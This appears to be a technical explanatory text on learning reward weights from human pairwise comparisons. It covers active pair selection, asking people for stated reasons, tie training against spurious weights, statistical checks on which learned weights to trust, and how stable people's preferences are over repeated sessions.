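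Learning the weights faster does not necessarily improve behaviour either. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) drew random weights for three robot tasks and checked whether weights closer to the user's own produced behaviour the user would value more. The average correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.6. In one navigation example, two estimates were equally close to the true weights, but one lost more than six times as much reward as the other. These results come from arbitrary weights rather than learned ones.

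### Choosing pairs for language models

Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight rules for choosing comparisons, using three language models with two to eight billion parameters. In each round they chose 125 to 1,000 comparisons from about 20,000 candidates and retrained the reward model. Two versions of D-optimal design, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, gave the fastest learning and the most stable results, especially when rounds were small and retraining was frequent. However, another reward model supplied the answers, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge the chosen pairs.

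Shrinking the volume of plausible weights is not always the best goal. If we only want to know which option in each pair is better, it is pointless to keep measuring a margin that is clearly positive. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

$$D(d) - |\hat w^\top d|$$

where $D(d)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the margin. This value is positive only if the interval includes zero. In one of their examples, each pair isolates a single feature, and all the weights are 1 except one of size $\varepsilon$. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers, where $d$ is here the number of features, while theirs needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these are 2,000 and 120, ignoring constants and logarithms.

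The theory excludes exact ties, but two flats that differ only in irrelevant features are exactly tied. The rule could therefore keep choosing such pairs even though there is no preference to find.

Zhao and Jun also tested their rule on existing human judgements of chatbot answers, using fixed features from a small language model. Weights learned from the pairs it chose predicted new judgements more accurately than weights learned using five alternatives, including random choice. D-optimal design did well at first and then stalled, while always asking about the closest pair started slowly and caught up. In a separate simulation, asking about the closest pair did much worse than any other method, because 40 of the 100 pairs were nearly tied and differed in almost the same way. Most questions went to those pairs, leaving few about other kinds of difference.

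The least encouraging result for active selection comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which found that it improved models' answers no more than random choice did and took about 20 times as long per round. The study trained models of up to seven billion parameters with Direct Preference Optimization, collecting new comparisons from AI judges during training. Active selection did prevent some training runs from collapsing. With one small model, random choice lowered average scores on standard tests by 10 to 12 percentage points under two of the judges, while active selection left them almost unchanged.

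Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which first picks the prompts where the model's answers are most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. This is almost the opposite of choosing pairs with similar predicted rewards, so their results provide little evidence about D-optimal design or information gain. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Such pairs may be useful for showing a chatbot clearly better answers, but they are usually poor for measuring weights.

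### Hard judgements and early mistakes

The 100 pairs that could replace 250 random ones would be unpleasant to answer. The flats in each pair would differ a lot on many features but be almost equally good overall, so the person would pick the better one only about 60% of the time, compared with 72% for random pairs. The calculation already allows for this noise, but not for people who give up and guess. When answers are nearly even, guessing on a share $g$ of the pairs multiplies the information by about $(1-g)^2$. If the difficulty made the person guess on slightly more than a third of these pairs, their advantage over random pairs would disappear.

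Selecting pairs by information gain avoids those the model predicts will be hard, but this depends on the model being right, which Bıyık and colleagues name as a limitation of their approach. The model can make a pair look easy because one flat has a much higher reward, even though the person finds it hard to weigh up 20 differences at once. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that methods based on optimal design often rely on local approximations to the reward model. If the early weights are wrong, the pairs these methods recommend may not be informative. Careful selection also doesn't remove errors that would persist with more data. If photos sway the person's answers, we would only reach the spurious weight of 0.3 sooner.

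Early mistakes do the most damage when each answer permanently rules out some weights. In the second bisection question, there is a 20% chance that the person mistakenly picks the larger flat, which costs three units more. If they do, the search continues between 0.75 and 1, and no later answer can bring the estimate below 0.75, which is 0.19 above the true value of 0.56. Toubia and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each answer might be wrong, so weights that conflict with it become less plausible but remain possible. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the answers has the same effect.

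Choosing pairs adaptively also makes it harder to say how accurate the final weights are. Many standard confidence bounds assume that the choice of pairs did not depend on earlier answers. To satisfy this condition, the version of Zhao and Jun's method with a full guarantee repeats every question from its main rounds and fits the final weights only to the new answers. If someone is willing to give 100 answers about flats, at most 50 can then be used to find good pairs.

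## What else can people be asked besides which option is better?

Even a well-chosen pair of flats has only two possible answers, so each answer carries at most one bit of information, and less if it is predictable or the person makes mistakes. If we knew how consistent the person is but nothing about what they want, their answer to a random pair would carry about 0.21 bits about the weights on average, because the other 0.79 bits would be noise. All 100 answers would carry at most 21 bits, or about one bit per weight.

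An answer also doesn't show which feature decided it. In the pair with margin 1.8, flat A is one unit larger and one unit cheaper than flat B. If A is also two units higher up and the person picks it, that answer pulls the weight on storey up twice as hard as the weight on floor area, because the pull is proportional to the feature difference. Other pairs usually correct this, since the preferred flat is just as often the lower one, but they can't if the two features always go together. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one, so the robot may learn to pick up red boxes.

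### Which feature mattered most?

The simplest remedy is to ask. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, follow each comparison with a question about which feature was most responsible for the choice. With 20 features, the answer can carry up to $\log_2 20 = 4.3$ bits. They assume that the person names feature $f$ with probability

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w_f |d_f|}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, w_j |d_j|}}$$

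where $d_f$ is the feature difference and $\beta$ measures how reliably people identify the feature that contributed most. We first have to reverse features that people dislike, so that rent becomes cheapness. Otherwise the formula would make the person less likely to name rent than an irrelevant feature. In a pilot study, Basu and her co-authors estimated $\beta$ at 3.8. If the same value applied to the flats, the person would name floor area in 53% of pairs like the one with margin 1.8, rent in 25%, and each of the other 18 features in about 1%.

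Asking for a reason helps against spurious weights because a feature that differs a lot and still goes unnamed probably has little weight. Suppose flat A is again two units higher up, and the person picks it and names floor area as the reason. The choice alone raises the odds of a storey weight of 0.5 over a weight of zero by a factor of 1.10. The stated reason lowers those odds by a factor of 1.52, so they end up lower than they started.

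Basu and colleagues tested the feature question on driving styles, using seven features such as speed and distance to other cars. They simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 questions. Adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and led to better driving in new situations, whether or not the simulated people made mistakes. Letting people say "I don't know" when several features contributed about equally also helped. For one set of true weights, this option raised the probability that the algorithm assigned to weights close to the true ones after 40 questions from 0.6 to about 0.8. When the algorithm also accounted for possible "I don't know" answers in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.23. The researchers suspect that volume removal, the rule they used for choosing questions, caused this drop.

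Ten students then answered 20 questions of each type. In ten new situations, they saw one drive based on each learned reward and chose the drive based on the reward learned with feature questions 74% of the time. The study matched the number of questions but not the effort, so comparisons alone might have done better if the students had spent the extra time answering more of them.

People don't always know why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned its position. A mistaken reason can still be useful for learning preferences. If someone looking for a flat is swayed by photos but says floor area decided it, their answer counts against the spurious weight on photos,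 though it also makes floor area look more important than it is.

### Features that people leave out

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) ask people to compare the options feature by feature and to say which features mattered. If the person doesn't mention a feature, the method treats it as irrelevant to that choice. It then adds copies of the comparison with the two options' values on that feature swapped and the answer unchanged.

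Suppose the person explains a choice by floor area, rent and daylight. Each of the 17 unmentioned features can be swapped between the two flats or left alone, which gives $2^{17}$ = 131,072 versions of the pair, including the original. The preferred flat is on the higher storey in half of them and on the lower storey in the other half. If we do this for all 100 pairs, the fitted weight on storey is exactly zero, because a positive weight would fit the data no better than a negative one of the same size. Standard errors calculated from all 13 million comparisons would be meaningless, however, because the copies are not new answers.

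A relevant feature that the person forgets to mention also gets a weight of zero. If they explained every choice by floor area alone, rent and daylight would both have zero weight. If they mentioned rent only some of the time, it would get a weight, but probably one that is too small.

Peng and colleagues first simulated people choosing mushrooms with six features, such as colour and smell. Their method needed fewer comparisons than ordinary training to find the best mushroom, and the advantage was largest when only one feature mattered. They then used real people's descriptions of preferences between flights with eight features. The language model GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features, and the method again learned faster.

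In a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, researchers gave the participants a reward function to work from. The results therefore show that people can report which features matter when they have just read that information, which is much easier than working out why they like a flat. Participants who added descriptions did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, but with 12 people per group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

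A stricter approach is to leave a feature out of the model until the person has named it. Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, used this approach in simulations with 200 features, of which about 20 mattered. The simulated people rated each option and named the features they liked or disliked. All the methods in the main comparison used the named features, so the experiment does not show how much naming them helped.

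### Reasons in plain language

When a robot learns from camera images, there may be no list of features to choose from. Hwang and colleagues instead let the person give a reason in a sentence, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction in the space where a neural network represents the robot's movements. The method splits each movement's representation into the part along that direction and the remainder. It then trains the reward to predict the person's choice from the part along that direction, with a penalty if the remainders give the two movements different rewards.

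If someone chose a flat because it was larger, floor area would have to explain the choice and all the other differences would have to cancel out, but they often don't. In the pair with margin 0.1, floor area contributes 1.0, and rent and daylight together contribute −0.9. Hwang and colleagues therefore also tried a looser version, in which the stated reason only has to count for more than everything else.

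In one set of tests, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. The researchers then swapped the colours. The next table shows how often the reward learned with the strict version of the method ordered the new pairs correctly after 1,000 comparisons per task.

| Task with swapped colours | No reasons, one task | No reasons, several tasks | With reasons, several tasks |
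|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up (two tasks) | 54% | 60% | 82% |
| Placing (two tasks) | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| Picking up (four tasks) | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| Pulling (four tasks) | 87% | 91% | 86% |

Reasons helped a lot with picking up but slightly reduced accuracy in the pulling task. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, accuracy for picking up was still 78%, so asking for one occasionally may be enough. But a program supplied all the reasons, and in this test they were all the same sentence. A designer could have given the robot that information once, before training. The experiment didn't test how well the method works with reasons from real people, which would sometimes be vague or wrong.

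### Why ties reduce spurious weights

Ties don't require the person to explain anything. Suppose two flats have the same floor area, rent and daylight, but one is two units higher up. The person has no reason to prefer either, so we can add the pair to the data with a random answer, or add it twice, once with each answer. Moya and colleagues call this tie training. They proposed it because, according to their theorems, spurious weights can remain even after more comparisons of the usual kind.

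It seems odd that random answers could teach a model anything. The explanation lies in the loss, which is the negative log-likelihood. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, write the loss for a tie, averaged over both answers, as

$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(w) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad m = w^\top d$$

Its slope is

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{tie}}(w) = \tfrac12 \tanh\!\Big(\frac m2\Big)\, d$$

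where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is zero at zero and has the same sign as $m$. The loss is smallest when the learned margin $m$ is zero, which means that the model is indifferent between the two flats. The feature difference $d$ is zero for floor area, rent and daylight, so the tie doesn't pull on those weights at all.

After 100 comparisons, the largest spurious weight is typically 0.48. If it is the weight on storey, the model predicts a margin of 0.96 and gives the higher flat a 72% chance of being chosen. An answer in favour of the higher flat then raises the weight by only 0.28 × 2 = 0.55, while the less expected answer, in favour of the lower flat, reduces it by 0.72 × 2 = 1.45. On average, the tie therefore reduces the weight by 0.45, and the two effects cancel only when the weight is zero.

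The relevant weights can still change indirectly if irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones. When the weight on an irrelevant feature shrinks, the weights on the relevant features it had partly replaced change to compensate. Moya and colleagues simulated this with a correlation of 0.5. As they added ties, the relevant weights moved towards the values they would have had without the irrelevant features, until about a fifth of the original gap remained.

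### How much spurious weight remains

Corollary 6.3 in the same work gives the size of the effect for small margins and unlimited data. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary comparisons in the data, $v_0$ the variance of the irrelevant feature differences in those comparisons, and $v_t$ their variance in the ties. The share of the spurious weights that remains is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\, v_0}{\alpha\, v_0 + (1-\alpha)\, v_t}$$

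If 75% of the pairs are ordinary comparisons and the variance is five times as large in the ties, up to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 5) = 37.5% of the spurious weight could remain. The weight of 0.3 on photos would then fall to 0.11 or less. With 10% ties, up to 64% could remain, and with 50% ties, up to 17%. Removing it completely would require using only ties, but then we would learn nothing about what the person wants.

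The formula assumes that the irrelevant features have the same variance and don't correlate with each other. It also assumes that adding ties doesn't strengthen whatever caused the spurious weights. This second assumption is certain to hold only when irrelevant and relevant features are uncorrelated. In a linear simulation with 8,000 pairs, the measured reductions matched the formula.

We can do a similar calculation for the spurious weights left by 100 comparisons of flats. Suppose we add 33 ties that differ in all 17 irrelevant features, again with five times the usual variance. If we count each tie as half a choice for each flat, the typical spurious weight falls from 0.23 to about 0.07, and the largest from 0.48 to about 0.15. If we instead count each tie as a choice of one flat at random, they fall only to about 0.13 and 0.27, because the random choices add noise.

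But we can construct such ties only if we know which 17 features are irrelevant, and then we could just leave those features out. Ties are more useful when we can't leave features out, for instance because a neural network mixes them together. They are also useful when the person tells us that two flats are equally good and we don't know why. If one flat is a unit larger and 1.25 units more expensive, we learn that the person would pay 1.25 units of rent for a unit of floor area. Nineteen exact ties, none of them implied by the others, would determine all 20 weights up to a common factor.

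The options in a tie don't have to be exactly equal. Suppose the relevant features in the ties differ with a variance of 0.1 instead of zero. With 25% ties and independent features, Moya and colleagues' formula implies that the relevant weights would shrink by about 3%, while the spurious ones would still fall to 37.5% of their original size. If the relevant features differed as much as the irrelevant ones, the random answers would shrink all the weights alike, so the ties would not reduce the spurious weights relative to the relevant ones.

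### Experiments with ties

In the neural-network simulation from the section on persistent errors, accuracy stayed at about 25% when the researchers reversed the relation between the irrelevant features and quality. To make ties for training, they copied an option, flipped the sign of all the copy's irrelevant inputs, and paired the copy with the original. When ties made up a quarter of the training data, accuracy under the reversal rose to about 70%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed the same. An ideal scorer that used only the relevant inputs could reach about 90%, so the ties removed much, but not all, of the reliance on irrelevant inputs.

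Ties had little visible effect in the smaller training sets of a few thousand pairs, where sampling error still dominated. Accuracy reached 70% only at around 32,000 pairs. In the calculation for the flats, ties help after only 100 comparisons because a linear model with 20 known features can use a tie directly, whereas the neural network first has to learn how the inputs relate to quality.

Moya and colleagues also added ties to their experiment with hotel descriptions, in which irrelevant details such as building age correlated with quality during training. Each tie paired two hotels of nearly equal quality and had a random answer, and ties made up 30% of the training data. In one version, the researchers gave one hotel the best irrelevant details and the other the worst. In another, the details correlated with quality as usual, so the two hotels looked similar.

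| Training data | Correlation holds | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Ties with similar irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Ties with contrasting irrelevant details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Contrasting ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation from 64% to 87% without reducing it on familiar data. Both versions added the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the ten-point difference between them. The model did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, probably because random details can sway the model's choice in any close pair, while reversed details differ little between two hotels of similar quality.

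In a separate series of runs, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from 64.1% to 75.5% when ties made up just 10% of the data. It reached 86.4% when they made up half.

### Choosing the ties that help most

A tie has no effect on training if the model already gives both options the same reward, because the slope of the tie loss is zero when the margin is zero. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore train a model on ordinary comparisons first, use it to predict the margin of every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the comparisons and the selected ties.

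Suppose the learned weights are 0.48 on storey and 0.05 on the age of the building. A tie between options two units apart in storey has a predicted margin of 0.96, while a tie between options two units apart in age has a margin of 0.1. The first tie pulls on its weight about nine times as hard. A large margin also suggests that the tie will improve the model, by lowering the weights that contribute most to its mistakes. If the irrelevant differences follow a normal distribution similar to that in the ordinary comparisons, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, where $m$ is the predicted margin. The expected benefit of the tie on storey is then about 86 times that of the tie on age.

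The next table compares the rule with random selection from the same pool. Accuracy again means accuracy on tests with the correlation reversed. In the emoji task, the safe answer was always the preferred one, and during training it usually contained more emojis.

| Test | Selected ties | Random ties that did no better |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
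| Hotel descriptions | 300 | 750 |
| Emojis | 500 | 750 |

With 500 ties, accuracy on hotels was 92.1% when the ties were selected and 74.6% when they were random. On emojis, it was 68.4% and 59.3%. A method that estimates the effect of each tie from the curvature of the loss needs more computation and did no better overall.

However, the rule could backfire if some pairs in the pool are not really tied. The model may predict a large margin either because of a spurious weight or because one option is better. The rule would select both kinds of pair, and the second kind would teach the model to ignore a real difference. The study starts with a pool of ties and doesn't address how to construct a reliable one.

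### Who decides that two options are equal?

In these experiments the researchers defined what made an option good, so they could produce ties at will. With real preferences, somebody has to judge whether two options are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify, because human feedback is noisy and reward models are imperfect. Readers discussing the work online added that the judge may share the bias the ties are supposed to remove.

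The photos in the flat advertisements, which have a spurious weight of 0.3, illustrate this. Suppose one advertisement has two more units of photos than the other, and the person finds the two flats equally good. The photos have made that flat seem better by 0.6, so it must really be worse by 0.6. A model with a weight of 0.3 on photos and the right weights on everything else predicts a tie, so training on the pair does nothing to reduce the spurious weight.

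The researchers reply that tie training is meant to stop a model from drawing the wrong conclusion from correct answers, and that it can't correct wrong answers. It can still help if someone judges the ties more carefully than the ordinary comparisons. If the person visited both flats before calling them equal, the photos would affect their judgement less, and training on those ties would reduce the weight on photos. The learned reward could then become about as good as the careful judgements, but no better. Sometimes we can avoid the need for a judgement, for example by showing the same flat with two different sets of photos.

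The researchers argue against asking judges who can recognise near-ties which option is slightly better, because slight preferences add little information and are especially easy for irrelevant features to distort. Suppose flat A is really better by 0.1, but flat B has two more units of photos. B then seems better by 0.5, and the person picks it 62% of the time, whereas a coin toss would pick it only half the time.

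Another reader thought that changing the data to weaken the spurious correlation was close to cheating. Designers could break a known correlation by collecting pairs in which the better option has less of the irrelevant feature, but they would have to know which feature to look for. With ties, they don't need to know, as long as the options happen to differ in that feature. If someone rewrites a chatbot's answer without changing its quality, the two versions may differ in length, tone and many other features nobody listed.

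## How can one tell which learned weights to trust?

The fit to the 100 answers produces 20 weights, but the list doesn't show which three are real preferences and which 17 are coincidences. Several checks can help tell them apart. The easiest reuse the same answers, while others need new answers or a second session with the same person. Checks that reuse the answers can only detect sampling error. With enough data, the weight of 0.3 on photos would pass all of them, because the answers do depend on the photos.

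### Intervals around each weight

Most software reports a standard error for each weight, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If storey happens to get the largest spurious weight, 0.48, its interval runs from 0.03 to 0.93, which excludes the true weight of zero.

A profile-likelihood interval doesn't require the error to be symmetric. We fix one weight at some value, refit the other 19 and measure how far the log-likelihood drops below its maximum. The interval contains every value for which the drop is less than 1.92. This works even when the estimate is infinite. For the person who chose the brighter flat in all ten pairs that differed by one unit of daylight, the interval runs from 1.55 to infinity, so the answers give a lower limit for the daylight weight but no upper limit.

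A posterior interval combines the answers with a prior, such as the distribution of weights in the population. A 95% interval contains the true weight 95% of the time on average over people from that population, but not for each person. The section on pooling describes a person afraid of heights whose true weight on storey was −0.7, when the average was 0.3. After 11 answers, that person's interval would contain the true weight only about 72% of the time.

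With many features, the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. The standard error formula estimates the noise from the fitted probabilities, which are too extreme when there are only five answers per weight, so it underestimates how often the person gives surprising answers. In Sur and Candès's simulation with 800 features, the weight on an irrelevant feature had a standard deviation of 4.75, but all 10,000 standard errors that the software reported for one such feature were below 4.5.

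By their theory, software would typically report a standard error of about 0.30 for an irrelevant weight in the flats example, when the actual figure is about 0.35. The interval for a relevant feature is also centred too far from zero, because the estimated weights are about 1.3 times their true size. For floor area, a 95% interval would contain the true weight only about 80% of the time.

Profile-likelihood intervals have the same problem. For the flats, the limit on the fall in log-likelihood should be about 2.6 instead of 1.92. Sur and Candès derive the correction. In a simulation with ten observations per feature, the corrected test wrongly marked 5.0% of irrelevant features as significant at the 5% level. This correction, like the one they derive for inflated weights, requires an estimate of how strong the preferences are.

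### Refitting on parts of the data

Another way to measure uncertainty is to refit the weights to many random samples of the answers and see how much the weights vary. The bootstrap does this by drawing 100 answers with replacement from the original 100. Each sample contains only about 63 different pairs on average, and it usually takes roughly 50 to get a finite estimate of the weights for the flats. The refitted weights would therefore vary too much, and some would be infinite.

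Stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced, avoids this by using a method such as the L1 penalty:

1. Draw a random half of the comparisons.
2. Fit the weights with a penalty that keeps only a few features.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often each feature is kept.
4. Select the features kept in at least a share $\pi$ of the fits.

If each fit keeps $q$ of the $d$ features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features selected is at most

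$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,d}$$

With 20 features, four kept per fit and a threshold of 90%, the bound on the average number of irrelevant features selected is 1. By a rough calculation, the actual average would be about 0.01, but the real preferences would often miss the threshold too. Floor area would pass in about 60% of surveys, rent in 30% and daylight in 5%. Lowering the threshold to 60% would raise these figures to about 90%, 70% and 27%. The average number of irrelevant features selected would rise to 0.24, and the bound to 4.

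*Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) notes that the bound assumes every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be kept. This is true for independent features like those of the flats, but not if the number of rooms correlates with floor area. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) uses both halves of every split and derives bounds that allow a lower threshold for the same protection.

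We can also look for the few answers on which a result depends most. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) does this for rankings of language models. It uses an approximation to find the most influential comparisons, removes them and refits the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Removing a handful can change which models rank highest. The check takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 comparisons. For the flats, removing about a dozen of the 100 answers would reduce a learned weight of 0.5 on daylight to zero, while removing only about four would do the same to a weight of 0.2 on storey.

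Results can be much more stable with answers from many people. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and estimated the preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. But this check can't detect a bias shared by most of the judges, because it would appear in both halves.

### Dummy features and knockoffs

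A column of random numbers added to the data is certain to be irrelevant, so its fitted weight is one example of how large a spurious weight can be. If we added one such dummy feature to the flats data at a time, and repeated this 1,000 times with new random numbers, the dummies' weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.35. This spread includes the extra uncertainty that the reported 0.30 misses. The largest of 17 such weights would typically be 0.73, so a learned weight of 0.7 on storey would be unremarkable.

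Adding 20 dummy features at once would be a mistake, because 40 features for 100 answers is about the point at which the estimates become infinite.

Independent dummies also understate how much the weights of correlated features vary by chance. If rooms and floor area have a correlation of 0.9, the weight on rooms varies more than twice as much as the weight on a column of random numbers. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014) solves this for linear regression with dummies called knockoffs. Each knockoff is an artificial copy of one feature and has the same correlations with all the other features as the original. The knockoff of rooms therefore also has a correlation of 0.9 with floor area. Knockoffs are constructed without using the answers, so they have no effect of their own.

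We then fit all the originals and knockoffs together and calculate

$$W_j = |\hat w_j| - |\tilde w_j|$$

where $\tilde w_j$ is the weight on the knockoff of feature $j$. For an irrelevant feature, $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values is an estimate of how many large positive ones are spurious. The method selects all features with $W_j \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest positive threshold satisfying

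$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below $q$. A later version, model-X knockoffs, extends the guarantee to logistic regression when the distribution of the features is known, as it is when the researcher generates the pairs at random. *Gold after Randomized Sand* (2025) tested a variant on simulated Bradley–Terry comparisons, where each object had its own score and the aim was to find which objects differed. The variant kept the false discovery rate at the desired level.

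Knockoffs are a poor fit for the flats, however. The numerator is at least 1, so with $q$ = 10% the method has to select at least ten features or none. Only three features matter, so it would almost always select none. Correlation between features is also a problem, because the knockoff of rooms would have a correlation of about 0.8 with rooms, making it hard to tell which of the two the answers depend on.

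### Correcting for 20 tests

To reduce the 58% chance of a false finding among the 17 irrelevant features, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 20 features, each weight has to pass at the 0.25% level, which means being at least 3.02 standard errors from zero. For an irrelevant feature of the flats that is

$$3.02 \times 0.233 = 0.70$$

With the correction, the chance of any false finding falls to about 4% by the large-sample formula. But daylight would pass the corrected test in only about one survey in six, even though its true weight is 0.5. Rent would pass in half of surveys and floor area in 70%. To give daylight an 80% chance of passing, we would need about 360 comparisons, compared with 190 for a single uncorrected test.

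The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false finding. It compares the p-value of the $k$-th most significant feature with $k \times 5\%/20$. If floor area and rent have passed, daylight has to pass at the 0.75% level, or 2.67 standard errors, which it does about a quarter of the time. *Adjusting the Benjamini-Hochberg method for controlling the false discovery rate* (2021) warns that the method's guarantee is questionable for ordinary regression estimates unless the features are uncorrelated.

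Strict thresholds also make errors in the standard errors more serious. For the flats, each irrelevant feature would pass the 0.25% test about 0.9% of the time, so the chance of a false finding would be about 14% instead of 4%. Given the actual spread of 0.35, the threshold would have to be 1.06 to bring that chance back to 4%. A weight below the threshold may still reflect a real preference, so deleting daylight because it failed a Bonferroni test would be a worse mistake than keeping its uncertain weight.

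### Why held-out accuracy is a weak test

Fitting the weights to 80 answers and predicting the other 20 is too imprecise a test to show which weights to trust. A spurious weight of 0.5 lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and leaving out daylight lowers it by 1.7, but with only 20 predictions the standard error of the accuracy is ten points.

Correlated features are even harder to check this way, because moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the predictions. Suppose rooms and floor area have a correlation of 0.9, and floor area has a weight of 1.0. Splitting that weight equally between them lowers the expected accuracy from 71.6% to 71.3%, and moving all of it to rooms lowers the accuracy to 70.3%. We would need about 2,300 held-out answers to detect even the larger mistake reliably, 23 times as many as the person gave in total.

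High accuracy on ordinary pairs is little evidence about individual weights. Tien and colleagues' robots failed even with accuracy above 90%. Held-out accuracy is more useful for detecting severe overfitting, such as when weights fit all the training answers but predict new ones no better than chance.

### Changing one feature at a time

If a weight looks suspicious, we can test it directly. To test the weight on storey, for example, we show the person two descriptions of each of 20 flats, differing only in storey, by two units, and ask which they prefer. Someone who doesn't care about storey should pick the higher flat about half the time, and would produce a split of 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, with a probability of only 4%.

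These 20 answers contain about as much information about storey as the original 100, because the difference is twice as large and no other feature makes the answer predictable. They also test a single feature on new data, so the result needs no correction for 20 tests. The test can still miss a real preference. If the true weight on storey were 0.5, the test would detect it about half the time with 20 answers and about 80% of the time with 40.

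The test is better at showing whether a feature matters than how much. Hardly anyone would choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical flats, so the answers about rent would all agree and the estimated weight would be infinite. Measuring the size of the weight requires pairs that trade rent off against another feature. People may also guess the purpose of the test from seeing that only one thing differs, and pick the higher flat because they feel they should have an opinion. Mixing in other questions and showing the two versions as separate flats would make this less likely.

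With a neural network, we can change one feature of an option and see how the predicted reward changes, without collecting more human judgements. This shows whether the network relies on the feature, but not whether people care about it. It is also hard to change only one property of a text, because a longer answer, for example, usually contains different information too.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

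All these checks assume that the person has stable weights to find. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and every session included the same six pairs in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

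In the second study, participants gave their usual answer more than 98% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, and 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. The unusual answers took longer on average, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. Participants departed from their usual answer more often when the fitted weights gave both patients similar scores.

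The Bradley–Terry model already allows for such reversals. It predicts that a person will give their usual answer 86% of the time when the margin is 1.8. The more serious possibility is that the weights themselves change. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each session and compared the predictions for every possible pair of patients. As a baseline, they did the same with answers from a fixed rule that never makes mistakes.

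| Agreement between fitted models | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 79.9% | 77.7% |
| Same person, different sessions | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Fixed rule without mistakes | 90.3% | 89.3% |

They conclude that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the baseline leaves out the noise in human answers, which would reduce agreement even if the weights never changed. If the person looking for a flat compared 100 pairs on two occasions, and their true weights stayed the same, the two sets of learned weights would predict the same choice for only about 72% of new pairs. A better baseline would be a simulated person with fixed weights who makes as many mistakes as the real one. Boerstler and colleagues also note that models with different weights can make identical predictions, so agreement between predictions doesn't prove that the weights are stable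 either.

A larger study provides better evidence of real change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed kidney decisions by 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Models from different sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12), which a constant level of noise wouldn't produce.

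The most consistent people relied increasingly on their most important feature. Keswani and colleagues can't tell whether these people were getting tired or working out what they valued. We would probably want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second. The least consistent people seemed to keep changing which features mattered to them, but the evidence for this is weaker because the measure adds up squared changes in feature importance from session to session. It can therefore only grow, and noisy answers alone would make it grow quickly. Individually trained models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent people. This group's error rate also rose with time since training in three of four tests.

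Consistency may be lower for judgements about chatbots. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% where they had originally found one answer much better and 59% where they had found it only slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. The 68% can't be compared directly with the kidney results, because a person's first and second choices can both vary. Someone who makes their usual choice 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 68% of cases.

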